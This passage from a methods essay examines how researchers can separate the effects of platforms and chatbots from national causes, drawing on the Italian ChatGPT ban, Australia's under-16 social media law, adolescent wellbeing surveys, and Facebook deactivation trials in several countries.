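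Like the petition study, all three main analyses cover too few countries, and their standard errors treat each user as independent evidence. A rank test that treated countries as the units could not give a p-value below 0.25 with four countries, or 0.33 with three. Kreitmeir and Raschky partly address this with placebo dates, finding no comparable effects when they moved the ban to an earlier weekend or to the week before Easter 2022. This helps, but two dates cannot show how often Italian developers diverge from their neighbours by this much for ordinary reasons.

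### Why a short ban cannot reveal a slow harm

The Italian ban lasted long enough for studies to detect changes in daily coding, though their findings conflict. It was far too short for them to detect an effect on polarization. Suppose ChatGPT had been raising affective polarization by 9.3 points a decade, the rate of increase in the United States after 2000, and the ban stopped the rise completely. After four weeks the difference would be about 0.07 points. The sampling error of a survey of 1,000 partisans is between half a point and one point, at least seven times as large.

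Some effects of a system may also outlast a ban. A developer who loses a coding tool works differently the next morning, but someone whose view of the other party has hardened over five years of use may not soften it within a month. A ban might therefore have no visible effect on a harm that the system caused. ChatGPT was also only five months old in April 2023, so it had had little time to change a society.

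Evaluators looking for slow harms need a ban that lasts for years and that people largely obey.

### Australia's age limit

Australia meets the first of these conditions. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law doesn't bar all viewing, so under-16s can still be exposed to feed-ranking algorithms without an account.

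The online safety regulator both enforces the law and runs the official evaluation. The Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a baseline survey of more than 4,100 children aged 10 to 16 and their parents, with further rounds after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Some families also agreed to phone tracking and to having their data linked with school and health records. The final report is due in early 2028, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026).

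The first results, in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), are a before-and-after comparison. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in about three months. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

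Without a comparison group, these changes combine the law's effect with the effects of everything else that happened between November and April. The children were a few months older, which tends to increase social media use, and the summer holidays fell between the surveys. The baseline survey also ran past the start of the law, because three of the four panels that supplied respondents kept interviewing until 19 December, nine days after it took effect. The later rounds may lose many families, because the panels that supply most of the sample typically keep only about 30% of adults from one year to the next.

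Two independent teams used comparison groups. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the two groups differ only in whether the law applies to them, so a sudden jump in behaviour at the 16th birthday would be the law's effect.

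The researchers found no clear jump in the share of teenagers using social media every day. The estimated difference was −5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −92 to +83, which rules out almost nothing. Only 87 of the 408 teenagers who completed the follow-up were close enough to their 16th birthday to count in this estimate. The team had planned its sample size to detect a fall from 90% to 45%, so the study was unlikely to detect a moderate effect.

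Its simpler figures suggest an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Using unrounded figures, the younger group's use fell by about 17 points relative to the older group's. That calculation assumes parallel trends and depends on fewer than 100 older teenagers. Comparing ages within one country also misses any effect that the groups share. If 16-year-olds use Instagram less because their younger friends have left, the comparison understates the law's effect.

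Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, went outside Australia for a control group. In March and April 2026 they surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 and 300 Americans of the same ages. Among Australians aged 14 and 15, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week. The share who complied depends on what the figure would have been without the law:

- Australians aged 16 to 18, whom the law does not cover, had a rate of 87.1%. With that as the counterfactual, 1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1, or 27%, complied.
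- Americans aged 14 and 15 had a rate of 97.5%, which implies that 35% complied.

Both comparisons are confounded, because Australian teenagers use social media more as they age and Americans may use it more at every age. A difference-in-differences between ages and countries removes both confounders if the age gap would have been the same in the two countries without the law. In the US, use was about 95% at ages 16 to 18 and about 3 points higher at 14 and 15. In Australia, it was 23 points lower in the younger group than in the older one. Under that assumption, the law would have lowered use by about 26 points, and compliance would be about 29%. But the team surveyed both countries only after the law began, so nobody can check whether the age gaps matched before.

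Compliance may also be temporary. In a later version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) report that compliance had fallen to about 5% two months later. Teenagers had told them they would want roughly two thirds of their peers to comply before doing so themselves.

### What a synthetic Australia would need

None of these evaluations builds a synthetic Australia. That would require an outcome that Australia and many other countries have recorded in the same way, ideally every month for years before December 2025. Health records might provide that history if enough countries define the relevant diagnoses or prescriptions the same way, but a new survey cannot.

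The number of suitable donors is also shrinking. The University of Sydney's *Australia banned under-16s from social media* reports that, according to Australia's minister, more than a dozen countries have announced similar plans. Barnes and colleagues list others, including Britain and France. The University of Sydney piece also reports that New Zealand's parliament has a bill modelled on the Australian law. New Zealand would be a natural donor until such a law took effect there, after which it would be contaminated.

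As these laws spread, researchers can also study them as a staggered rollout if countries adopt age limits at different dates and surveys start before the laws take effect. Luke Wolfenden, a researcher on the study by Barnes and colleagues, called for timely and coordinated evaluation in an opinion piece that BMJ Group (2026) listed alongside the study.

Even a good comparison would measure the effect of the law rather than the effect of the platforms. Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points in the official survey. Suppose that losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 5 points on a scale of 100. If the law worked only through those lost accounts, average wellbeing among all children would rise by about half a point, which ordinary differences between countries could easily hide. Finding no change in Australia would therefore be weak evidence about whether the platforms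 do harm, unless many more children stop using them.

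## National causes that imitate or hide an effect: the case of adolescent wellbeing

Age limits like Australia's are based on the claim that social media has harmed adolescents' mental health. Part of the evidence is that, in several rich countries, teenagers' wellbeing got worse in the years when most teenagers there got smartphones. But many other things were changing in those countries too, and some of them can produce the same pattern as a harmful platform or hide a platform's harm.

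### Six national causes and how to detect them

| National cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A shock that coincides with the system's arrival, such as a recession or a rise in interest rates | People or outcomes that the system cannot reach change too | Placebo outcome, or a comparison between age groups |
| A trend already under way | The change starts before the system arrives | Placebo date |
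| Selective adoption: countries that adopt early or heavily were different to begin with | Adoption goes with the level of the outcome but not with later changes in it | Compare changes within each country, not levels between countries |
| A change in how officials or doctors record the outcome | A jump on the date of a new rule, in one category only | An outcome that someone records in another way |
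| A response by a government or platform | Restrictions, counselling or redesign follow a rise in the harm | End the analysis before the response |
| Spillover across borders | Unexposed countries change too, most of all those that share a language with exposed ones | Leave out the neighbours, or group countries by language |

All six causes can either imitate or hide an effect. For example, if a government hires school counsellors wherever teenagers use a platform most, the counselling may hide the platform's harm in the statistics.

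A placebo outcome is one that the suspected national cause would change but the system could not. *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* (Corredor-Waldron and Currie, 2023) describes how South Carolina moved children with public health insurance into managed care plans, which faced penalties if they screened too few children. Diagnoses of depression rose, but so did diagnoses of asthma. An evaluator who looked only at depression might have blamed phones. The rise in asthma, the placebo outcome here, suggests that doctors were detecting more illness in general.

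A placebo date, like the false launch date in the petition study, can reveal an existing trend. Suppose teenagers' wellbeing fell by 0.30 points in the four years after a platform launched. If it had also fallen by 0.25 points in the four years before, most of the later fall probably continues an older trend. Rambachan and Roth's bounds for difference-in-differences can then show how large an effect is still possible.

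Comparing age groups removes whatever affects everyone in a country equally. If life satisfaction falls by 0.8 points among people under 25 and by 0.2 among older people, the difference is 0.6 points. Like the Australian age comparisons, this figure leaves out any harm the two groups share. It still includes the effects of anything that harms young people more, such as expensive housing.

### The case for harm

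The *World Happiness Report*, an annual study that ranks countries by how people rate their lives, focused on social media in 2026. In its third chapter, *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause…*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents who use it today from the question of whether its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in depression and anxiety that followed in many Western countries. They think the safety question is easier, and they answer it with surveys of young people and the adults around them, company documents, and four kinds of academic study. They conclude that social media is not safe, and argue that the scale of the harm makes it plausible that social media also drove the earlier rise in depression and anxiety.

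A review of 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants found that cutting back on social media improved wellbeing by 0.22 standard deviations. One illustrative calculation applies this gain to a scale on which the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 indicates probable depression. About 7.7% of people would score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would fall by about a third, to 5.0%. This assumes that the gain is the same for everyone, including people who are already depressed, and that results from volunteers over a few weeks apply to a whole generation.

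In surveys by the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and rose significantly only in South Korea. A shared harm could produce this pattern, but so could any other cause common to all these countries, including a change in how pupils approached the questionnaire.

Studies of broadband rule out more alternative explanations. Researchers in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States compared places that got broadband at different dates, and all four teams found mental health worsened, especially among young people and women. Comparing places within a country removes the effect of a nationwide recession. But broadband brings much more than social media, as Haidt and Rausch acknowledge. The one study they cite that isolates a platform followed Facebook's arrival at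 American colleges between 2004 and 2006, when it was a text-based site for desktop computers.

They also report a contrary study, in which broadband expansion in the United States between 2000 and 2008 was associated with better wellbeing and fewer suicides. Its researchers attribute this mainly to stronger local economies. If they are right, an economic gain that arrives with the internet can hide a harm.

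### What 270,000 pupils reported

In 2022, pupils in 47 countries also told PISA how long they spent on social networks on a typical weekday. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, compared the answers of more than 270,000 of them with their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | None | Under 1 hour | 1–3 hours | 3–5 hours | 5–7 hours | Over 7 hours |
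|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls, 47 countries | 6.40 | 6.71 | 6.64 | 6.40 | 6.26 | 6.07 |
| Girls, UK and Ireland | 5.93 | 6.37 | 6.29 | 5.85 | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| Girls, Latin America | 6.53 | 6.73 | 6.65 | 6.50 | 6.37 | 6.16 |
| Boys, 47 countries | 7.09 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.20 |
| Boys, UK and Ireland | 6.79 | 6.85 | 6.87 | 6.67 | 6.56 | 6.32 |
| Boys, Asia | 6.75 | 6.87 | 6.93 | 6.90 | 6.93 | 6.87 |

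Among girls, satisfaction was highest for light users of social media and lowest for the heaviest users. Boys showed the same pattern only in Western Europe and the two English-speaking countries. Girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day were 49% more likely than light users to report low satisfaction (a score from 0 to 4), and 63% more likely in Western Europe.

Comparing pupils in the same country removes national causes, because a lockdown or recession affects both light and heavy users of social media, but it does not remove differences between the pupils. Twenge and her co-authors warn that PISA has no measure of family income and that unhappy pupils may turn to social media, which would produce the same pattern even if social media did no harm. Girls who never used social media were also less satisfied with life than light users, perhaps because some were poor or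 isolated.

The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are missing from these figures because pupils there did not answer the question about life satisfaction in 2022. Other surveys show the steepest declines in those countries.

### Similar use, different outcomes

The report's second chapter contains the best international evidence against a simple version of the claim. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, used the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in most countries to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. They compared people under 25 in 2006–2011 with those in 2020–2025:

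| | Change in life rating, under-25s | Under-25s who used social media in the past 30 days (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.81 | 95.5% |
| UK and Ireland | −0.42 | 99.7% |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | 96.0% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90.3% |

In a comparison of slightly different periods, young people had become happier in 85 of 136 countries. Time online explains little of the contrast. Helliwell and colleagues calculated that heavier American use accounts for only 8% of the extra decline among American girls, compared with Europe, and 5% among boys. They had to use the link between hours online and satisfaction found in the UK and Ireland, so the estimates would be too low if an hour online does more harm in the United States.

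Those percentages describe only the difference between regions, so they leave out any effect the regions share. Suppose social media lowered young people's ratings by 0.31 everywhere, which would account for the whole Western European decline. Other causes would then have to lower ratings by another 0.50 in the United States and the three countries grouped with it, and raise them by about 0.58 in Latin America. That is plausible, since average ratings for people of all ages rose by a full point or more in 21 countries over roughly this period. The Gallup figures are therefore evidence against social media being the dominant cause of change everywhere, but not against it having done moderate harm.

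The PISA answers allow a rough check on the size of such a harm. If all girls in the UK and Ireland had been as satisfied as the light users among them, their average would have been about 0.36 points higher. The same calculation for boys gives about 0.09. The average of the two, 0.22, is about half of the 0.42-point decline among under-25s there. This comparison favors the case for harm because it treats the whole association as an effect of use, and it relies on two surveys with different questions and age ranges. But it leaves out harm to a whole peer group, as when friends stop meeting in person, which Haidt and Rausch think could be much larger than the effects on individuals.

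In the Latin American surveys, the kind of platform also seems to matter. In Mexico, people who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives, while people who often used X, Instagram and TikTok generally had lower wellbeing. Helliwell and colleagues describe this as a contrast between social connection and algorithmic content. But Facebook also ranks its posts by algorithm, so these figures can't isolate the effect of feed-ranking algorithms.

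### Facebook adoption in 72 countries

Earlier work on a single platform clearly shows selective adoption. In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) combined Facebook's own user counts with Gallup answers from 946,798 people between 2008 and 2019. Over those years, the average share of people aged 13 to 34 who used Facebook daily rose from 4% to 70%.

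Facebook use and life satisfaction, both measured on scales from 0 to 100, were linked much more strongly between countries than within them over time. Between countries, 10 more daily users per 100 people were associated with 4.2 points more satisfaction. Within the average country over time, the same increase was associated with only 0.1 points more, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.4. Facebook evidently spread further in countries where people were already more satisfied, probably because those countries were richer. An evaluator who compared only levels would have attributed to Facebook a benefit that mostly comes from other national differences.

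The estimate within countries also makes a large harm unlikely. At the pessimistic end of its interval, a 66-point rise in daily use would lower satisfaction by 1.3 points out of 100, or 0.13 on Gallup's ladder. No country had a clearly negative link between daily use and life satisfaction, and two had a clearly positive one.

Haidt and other critics of platforms can fairly object that the younger group covers ages 15 to 34, so an effect on girls of 12 would not appear. The model also gives each country its own straight-line trend in wellbeing, which may absorb part of a gradual harm, as in the study of Facebook and protest. Facebook chose which countries to include, and the results do not cover Instagram or TikTok.

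Official reviews of this research have also disagreed. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### Diagnosis and hospital coding

Some of the most alarming figures come from American emergency departments, and Haidt cited them to a Senate subcommittee in 2022. Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us About Child Mental Health?*, examined visits by people aged 10 to 19. Recorded suicidal behaviours rose 233% between 2006 and 2021. Visits with suicidal ideation, or persistent thoughts of suicide, rose 459%, but visits for self-harm rose 71% and suicides rose 66%. The researchers conclude that mental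 disorders did become more common, but by less than 30% to 50%.

Several rules changed at times when an evaluator could easily mistake their effects for those of smartphones. In 2011, official guidelines recommended that doctors screen girls for depression every year from the age of 12, and insurers soon had to pay for the screening. From October 2016, hospitals were told to record suicidal ideation alongside other mental health diagnoses, which the earlier coding rules had prevented. Visits with suicidal ideation followed the same trend for girls and boys until 2011, then began to rise faster for girls.

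If phones harm girls in particular, we would expect a larger rise among girls. But the screening guidelines also singled out girls, so comparing girls with boys can't separate the two explanations. A better test is an outcome that depends less on the guidelines. In New Jersey, Corredor-Waldron and Currie found that recorded suicidal ideation rose sharply between 2008 and 2019, while self-harm, suicide attempts and suicides were essentially flat. New Jersey may not represent the country, though, because it has strict gun laws and a low suicide rate, and youth suicides did rise nationally.

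International surveys are a good test of this explanation, because American coding rules cannot change how a French or Australian teenager rates their life. But in 2020, Gallup switched from face-to-face to phone interviews in some regions, which may have changed who answered and how. It had always interviewed by phone in Western Europe and in the four countries with the steepest declines, so comparing those two groups is safer than comparing them with other regions.

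### The pandemic, the economy and language

The international data also show that the pandemic did not start the decline. Life satisfaction in PISA fell between 2015 and 2018. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, life ratings among people born after 1980 rose at first but were already falling in Gallup's 2016–2019 surveys. Worry among the young increased after 2020, but when Helliwell and colleagues left out 2020 to 2022, the increase was larger in those four countries and in Western Europe.

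Economic conditions are harder to rule out. People born before 1981 showed little change in life ratings in the four countries, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Helliwell and colleagues also found a negative link between having internet access on a phone and life ratings only in those four countries, plus the UK and Ireland when counted separately, and adjusting for national income per person barely changed the estimate. But these checks would miss an economic problem that falls mainly on the young, such as high rents or poor job prospects.

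Poverty may also change the size of the effect. Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing*, found that problematic use was associated with lower wellbeing in all 43 countries they studied, and that the association was stronger among adolescents from poorer families. A national downturn could then make the same platform more harmful, so it would be a source of effect heterogeneity as well as a confounder.

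Language might matter because English-speaking teenagers see much of the same content. Gracia and colleagues found the strongest links in Anglo-Celtic countries. But the declines differ a lot among countries that share the language. They were largest in the United States and Canada, smaller in Australia and New Zealand, and smaller again in the UK and Ireland. In French-speaking Quebec, young people's wellbeing fell significantly less than in the rest of Canada. Since Quebec shares a federal government with the other provinces, this suggests that language or culture has some influence. The difference could come from what young people see online or from their schools, families and friendships, which also differ between the two language groups.

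### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Nobody can list every national cause, but an evaluator can calculate how strong an unknown one would have to be. Take the 49% higher risk of low satisfaction among girls who use social media most, a risk ratio of 1.49. Suppose that social media has no effect at all. Some hidden cause is present in certain countries and multiplies the risk of low satisfaction there by R. If p1 is the share of the heaviest users who live in those countries and p0 is the share of light users who do, the cause alone would produce this ratio:

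risk ratio = [1 + p1 × (R − 1)] ÷ [1 + p0 × (R − 1)]

If 20% of light users live in the affected countries, these are the shares of heavy users needed to produce 1.49:

| The hidden cause multiplies the risk by | Share of heavy users who must live in affected countries |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 42% |

The statisticians Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele found the minimum for any such cause. If its links to exposure and to the outcome are equally strong, each must be at least

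RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the observed risk ratio. For 1.49 this gives 2.34. The hidden cause would have to be 2.34 times as common among heavy users as among light ones, and also multiply the risk of low satisfaction by 2.34. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger, but neither can be below 1.49. For Western European girls, whose ratio is 1.63, the figure is 2.64.

A cause specific to Latin America, where heavy use is most common, seems unlikely to explain the whole association between heavy use and low satisfaction. By the counts that Twenge and colleagues published, about 21% of the heaviest users among girls live in Latin America, compared with 11% of light users. With those shares, the regional cause would have to make low satisfaction about 12 times as common there as elsewhere. But average satisfaction among girls in Latin America is about 6.5, almost the same as among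 girls in all 47 countries.

A national cause is therefore a poor explanation for the association among girls, which also remains when researchers standardize the answers within each country. Differences between individual girls are a much more plausible explanation. Helliwell and colleagues found that within countries, girls' satisfaction has a correlation of −0.084 with hours on social media and +0.339 with a feeling of belonging at school. A hidden cause can fully account for a correlation between two variables if the product of its correlations with each of them equals that correlation. A cause as closely tied to satisfaction as belonging is would therefore need a correlation of only about 0.25 with hours on social media, since 0.25 × 0.339 is about 0.085. Loneliness that began before a girl opened her first account could plausibly have correlations that strong.

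## Running the same experiment in several countries

In a survey, loneliness that began before a girl opened an account can look like an effect of the platform. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who uses the platform, which spreads lonely people about evenly between the groups. National causes can't explain a difference between the groups either, because everyone in the trial lives in the same country at the same time.

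In the basic equation, people who leave a platform for the trial and people who keep using it share their country's fixed level, the common time change and the national causes. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels all three, leaving the effect of the use the leavers gave up, plus error. If a corruption scandal breaks halfway through and raises polarization by 4 points in both groups, the difference between them stays the same.

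The scandal may still change the system's effect, for example if people on the platform see more about it than people off it. A national event can therefore make a system more harmful in one country than in another, but evaluators no longer mistake the event's effects for the system's. When they repeat the trial elsewhere, they can compare effects instead of trends.

### The average effect and its spread

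Researchers usually combine such trials with a random-effects model. For country c, it is:

d(c) = m + u(c) + e(c)

- d(c) is the effect that researchers estimate in country c.
- m is the mean of the true effects across countries.
- u(c) is the distance of country c's true effect from that mean. Its variance, written τ², is the between-country variance, which measures effect heterogeneity.
- e(c) is sampling error, which shrinks as the trial gets larger.

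Suppose researchers pay people in five invented countries to leave a platform, and measure how much leaving changes their affective polarization, in standard deviations. A negative number means that leaving lowered polarization, so the platform had been raising it. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.04.

| Country | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of leaving | −0.20 | −0.16 | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

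The platform clearly raises polarization in A and B, and the mean hides it because D and E cancel them out. The model recovers the spread in three steps:

1. The variance of the five estimates is 0.0272.
2. Sampling error accounts for 0.04², or 0.0016, of that. The rest, 0.0256, is τ², so true effects have a standard deviation of 0.16 between countries.
3. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0272 ÷ 5), or 0.074.

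A 95% confidence interval for the mean, using the multiplier of 2.78 that suits five countries, runs from −0.21 to +0.19. It describes the average country. A government in a sixth country wants to know what the platform does there, which calls for a prediction interval:

m ± 2.78 × √(τ² + standard error of the mean²)

This runs from −0.50 to +0.48. More countries would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would stay wide because the countries really do differ.

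An evaluator who assumed the same true effect everywhere would get an interval from about −0.05 to +0.03, and might report precise evidence that the platform is harmless. With only five countries, the spread is also uncertain, and the data are compatible with a τ from about 0.09 to 0.47.

### Leaving Facebook in four countries

Real deactivation experiments have used different samples, lengths and outcomes. A negative polarization figure in this table, as in the invented one, means that hostility or disagreement fell when people left. All figures are in standard deviations.

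| Trial | People | Time off the platform | Effect on polarization | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018, Facebook | 2,897 | 4 weeks | −0.06 between parties (not significant); −0.10 on issues | Anxiety down 0.10 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019, Facebook | 353 | 1 week | +0.24 between ethnic groups | +0.18 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| United States, 2020, Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks | −0.031 between parties (not significant) | +0.060 |
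| United States, 2020, Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks | −0.030 between parties (not significant) | +0.041 (not significant after adjustment) |
| France, 2022, Facebook | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | Near zero | +0.05 |

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, predicted that people in Bosnia who left Facebook would feel warmer towards other ethnic groups. They ran the trial during the week in July when the country commemorates the genocide at Srebrenica. Contrary to their prediction, the people who left reported lower regard for the other groups and less willingness to cooperate with them.

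Asimovic and colleagues then tested whether where people lived could explain the result. In ethnically mixed towns, leaving Facebook had no effect on attitudes to other groups. In towns with little mixing, the effect was negative and highly significant. People who left Facebook also spent more time with friends and family, who in such towns mostly belong to the same group, and people tend to discuss a war with those closest to them. Facebook may have been the only place where people with no neighbours from another group could hear from its members.

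This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. About 60% of the people they told to leave finished the trial, compared with about 75% of those who stayed, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the design in Cyprus in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* and did not find the main effect again. They did find the same contrast between people with mixed and unmixed offline networks, but only among those who took part in 2021. Anxiety fell in Cyprus too.

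The two trials differ in too many ways to show that Facebook polarizes Americans and reconciles Bosnians. The American trial in 2018 measured divisions between political parties, and the Bosnian one measured divisions between ethnic groups. The American trial lasted a month before midterm elections, while the Bosnian one lasted a week around a day of mourning. The 2018 fall in polarization was also clear only for opinions on issues, and the fall in hostility between parties could have been due to chance. Randomization protects each country's estimate from national causes, but the differences between the trials were not randomized, so comparing them can't show whether country explains the different results.

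The French experiment helps to separate some of these explanations because it measured both kinds of hostility. During a presidential election, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, asked people to rate parties and ideological groups, as well as citizens with and without a North African or African immigrant background. Leaving Facebook had almost no effect on the gaps between these ratings. The type of group therefore does not seem to explain the conflicting results on its own, although feelings about immigrants in France may respond differently to leaving Facebook than feelings between former enemies in Bosnia.

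### Two ways to pool the results

Arceneaux and colleagues combined the 2018 American trial, the Bosnian trial and their own in a random-effects model. Leaving Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations on average and lowered knowledge of political news by 0.09. The average effect on polarization was about zero.

The effects on wellbeing and knowledge went in the same direction in all three countries, so those averages describe each country fairly well. The polarization average combines a decrease, an increase and a null result, which makes it closer to the invented example.

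The choice of model can even reverse the sign of the average. The Bosnian estimate is +0.24 (standard error 0.105), and the 2020 American estimate for Facebook is −0.031 (standard error about 0.016). A model that assumes a single true effect gives a weighted average of about −0.02, because the much larger American trial gets nearly all the weight. A random-effects model estimates τ at about 0.18, weights the two countries more equally, and gives an average of +0.08. With two countries, τ is estimated from a single difference, so neither average is very reliable.

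Pooling also assumes that people in each country gave up a similar amount of use. In the 2020 trial, the treatment cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83%. In France, only 38% of those told only to deactivate reported not checking their feed at all, even though the survey company's employees checked that the accounts were inactive. If leaving Facebook completely lowered polarization by 0.10 in both countries, a simple comparison of the groups would show about −0.08 where people gave up 83% of their use and −0.04 where they gave up 40%. The American researchers scaled up their estimates to account for this, and the French team did not.

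### The 2020 American trial

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) is by far the most precise of these trials. The team worked with researchers at Meta, which deactivated the accounts and supplied data on use. They paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The control group got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

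The estimates for affective polarization were close to zero. The confidence interval for Facebook includes reductions of up to 0.062 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.021 a year since 1978, so the point estimate of 0.031 equals about a year and a half of that rise. This is small, but not obviously trivial for five extra weeks without one app. Allcott and colleagues concluded that any effect of Facebook access is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

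The same team analysed happiness, depression and anxiety in a separate paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They reported that deactivating Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. Deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041, which did not meet their significance threshold after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Exploratory comparisons suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. All participants were adults, so the trial provides little evidence about 14-year-olds.

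Those gains depend on what replaced the platform. Most of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all the time saved by leaving Instagram, went to other smartphone apps. The trial therefore compared Instagram mainly with other apps, whereas the Bosnian trial compared Facebook partly with time with family. If people in different countries replace the same platform with different activities, its measured effects will differ.

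### WhatsApp before elections

In much of the world, political rumours spread through WhatsApp. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers paid people to stop opening images and videos on the app. According to *Does reducing exposure to image and video content on messaging apps*, a summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants' recall of false rumours then circulating fell by 0.38 standard deviations. Their recall of true headlines fell by less. But they were no better at judging which rumours were false, and neither polarization nor wellbeing changed.

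*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* extends this work to coordinated trials in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks before each country's election, participants either avoided images and videos on WhatsApp or limited their use of the app to 10 minutes a day. Both treatments reduced exposure to uncivil political discussion and misinformation. Because the teams gave the same instructions at the same point before each election, differences between the three countries are easier to interpret than the difference between the American and Bosnian trials.

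WhatsApp chats also have no feed-ranking algorithm, so an evaluator can use them to see how much exposure to false rumours remains on a service without one.

### One protocol in 23 countries

The largest attempt to measure directly how effects differ between countries is under way. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes to other groups, and wellbeing, then test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

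*Nature* accepted the study in principle, based on its methods, before the main data collection, which guards against publishing only striking results. The team ran pilots with 894 people in three countries but removed the results from the public version because it plans to ask academics and the public to predict the outcome. Data collection was due to continue throughout 2026, so the main results are still to come.

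If the 8,000 people are spread evenly across countries, each country will have about 350, or 175 in each group. Without adjustment for people's earlier answers, the estimate for one country would have a standard error of about 0.11 standard deviations. The wellbeing effects in earlier trials were about half that size, so the study will rarely be able to show whether social media harms people in a particular country, such as Kenya. It should estimate the average effect across countries much more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.02 from sampling alone.

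This design can detect large differences between countries more easily than small ones. If τ were 0.16, as in the invented example, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, well above the 0.11 expected from chance alone. If τ were 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 0.12, nearly indistinguishable from chance.

Explaining why the effect differs between countries will be even harder, because richer countries also tend to be more democratic and nobody can randomly assign national income. With 23 countries, a correlation between income and the size of the effect has to reach about 0.41 to be significant. That threshold is lower than the one for the twelve polarization trends, but comparing countries will still be open to the same confounders.

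### Changing the ranking instead of the access

Leaving a platform removes friends, groups, news and advertising along with the algorithm. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to change the order of posts and keep everything else the same.

Twitter created the best-known international test of this kind in 2016, when it began ranking its home timeline but kept a random 1% of accounts, called a holdout, on the old timeline with the newest posts first. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues measured how much further politicians' posts travelled among people with the ranked timeline than among people in the holdout. They studied Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States.

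In six of the seven countries, all but Germany, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 167% and of Liberal politicians' posts by 43%. A party's popularity in its country could not by itself explain these figures, because it would raise the party's reach in both groups. But the study measured only what people saw, not whether it changed their opinions or made them more hostile.

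*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extends this work to attitudes, though only in the United States. It tested several alternative ranking algorithms, which taken together lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. One algorithm promoted posts and comments containing nuance, compassion and personal stories while avoiding threats and moral outrage, and lowered polarization by 0.042. Another mixed in posts from a balanced set of verified news sources and lowered it by 0.044. These effects are about as large as the estimated effect of leaving Facebook in 2020, which suggests that the order of posts may account for much of the small effect these short trials detect. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures and samples.

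### Two weeks without a chatbot

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the deactivation design to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, and randomly assigned half to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

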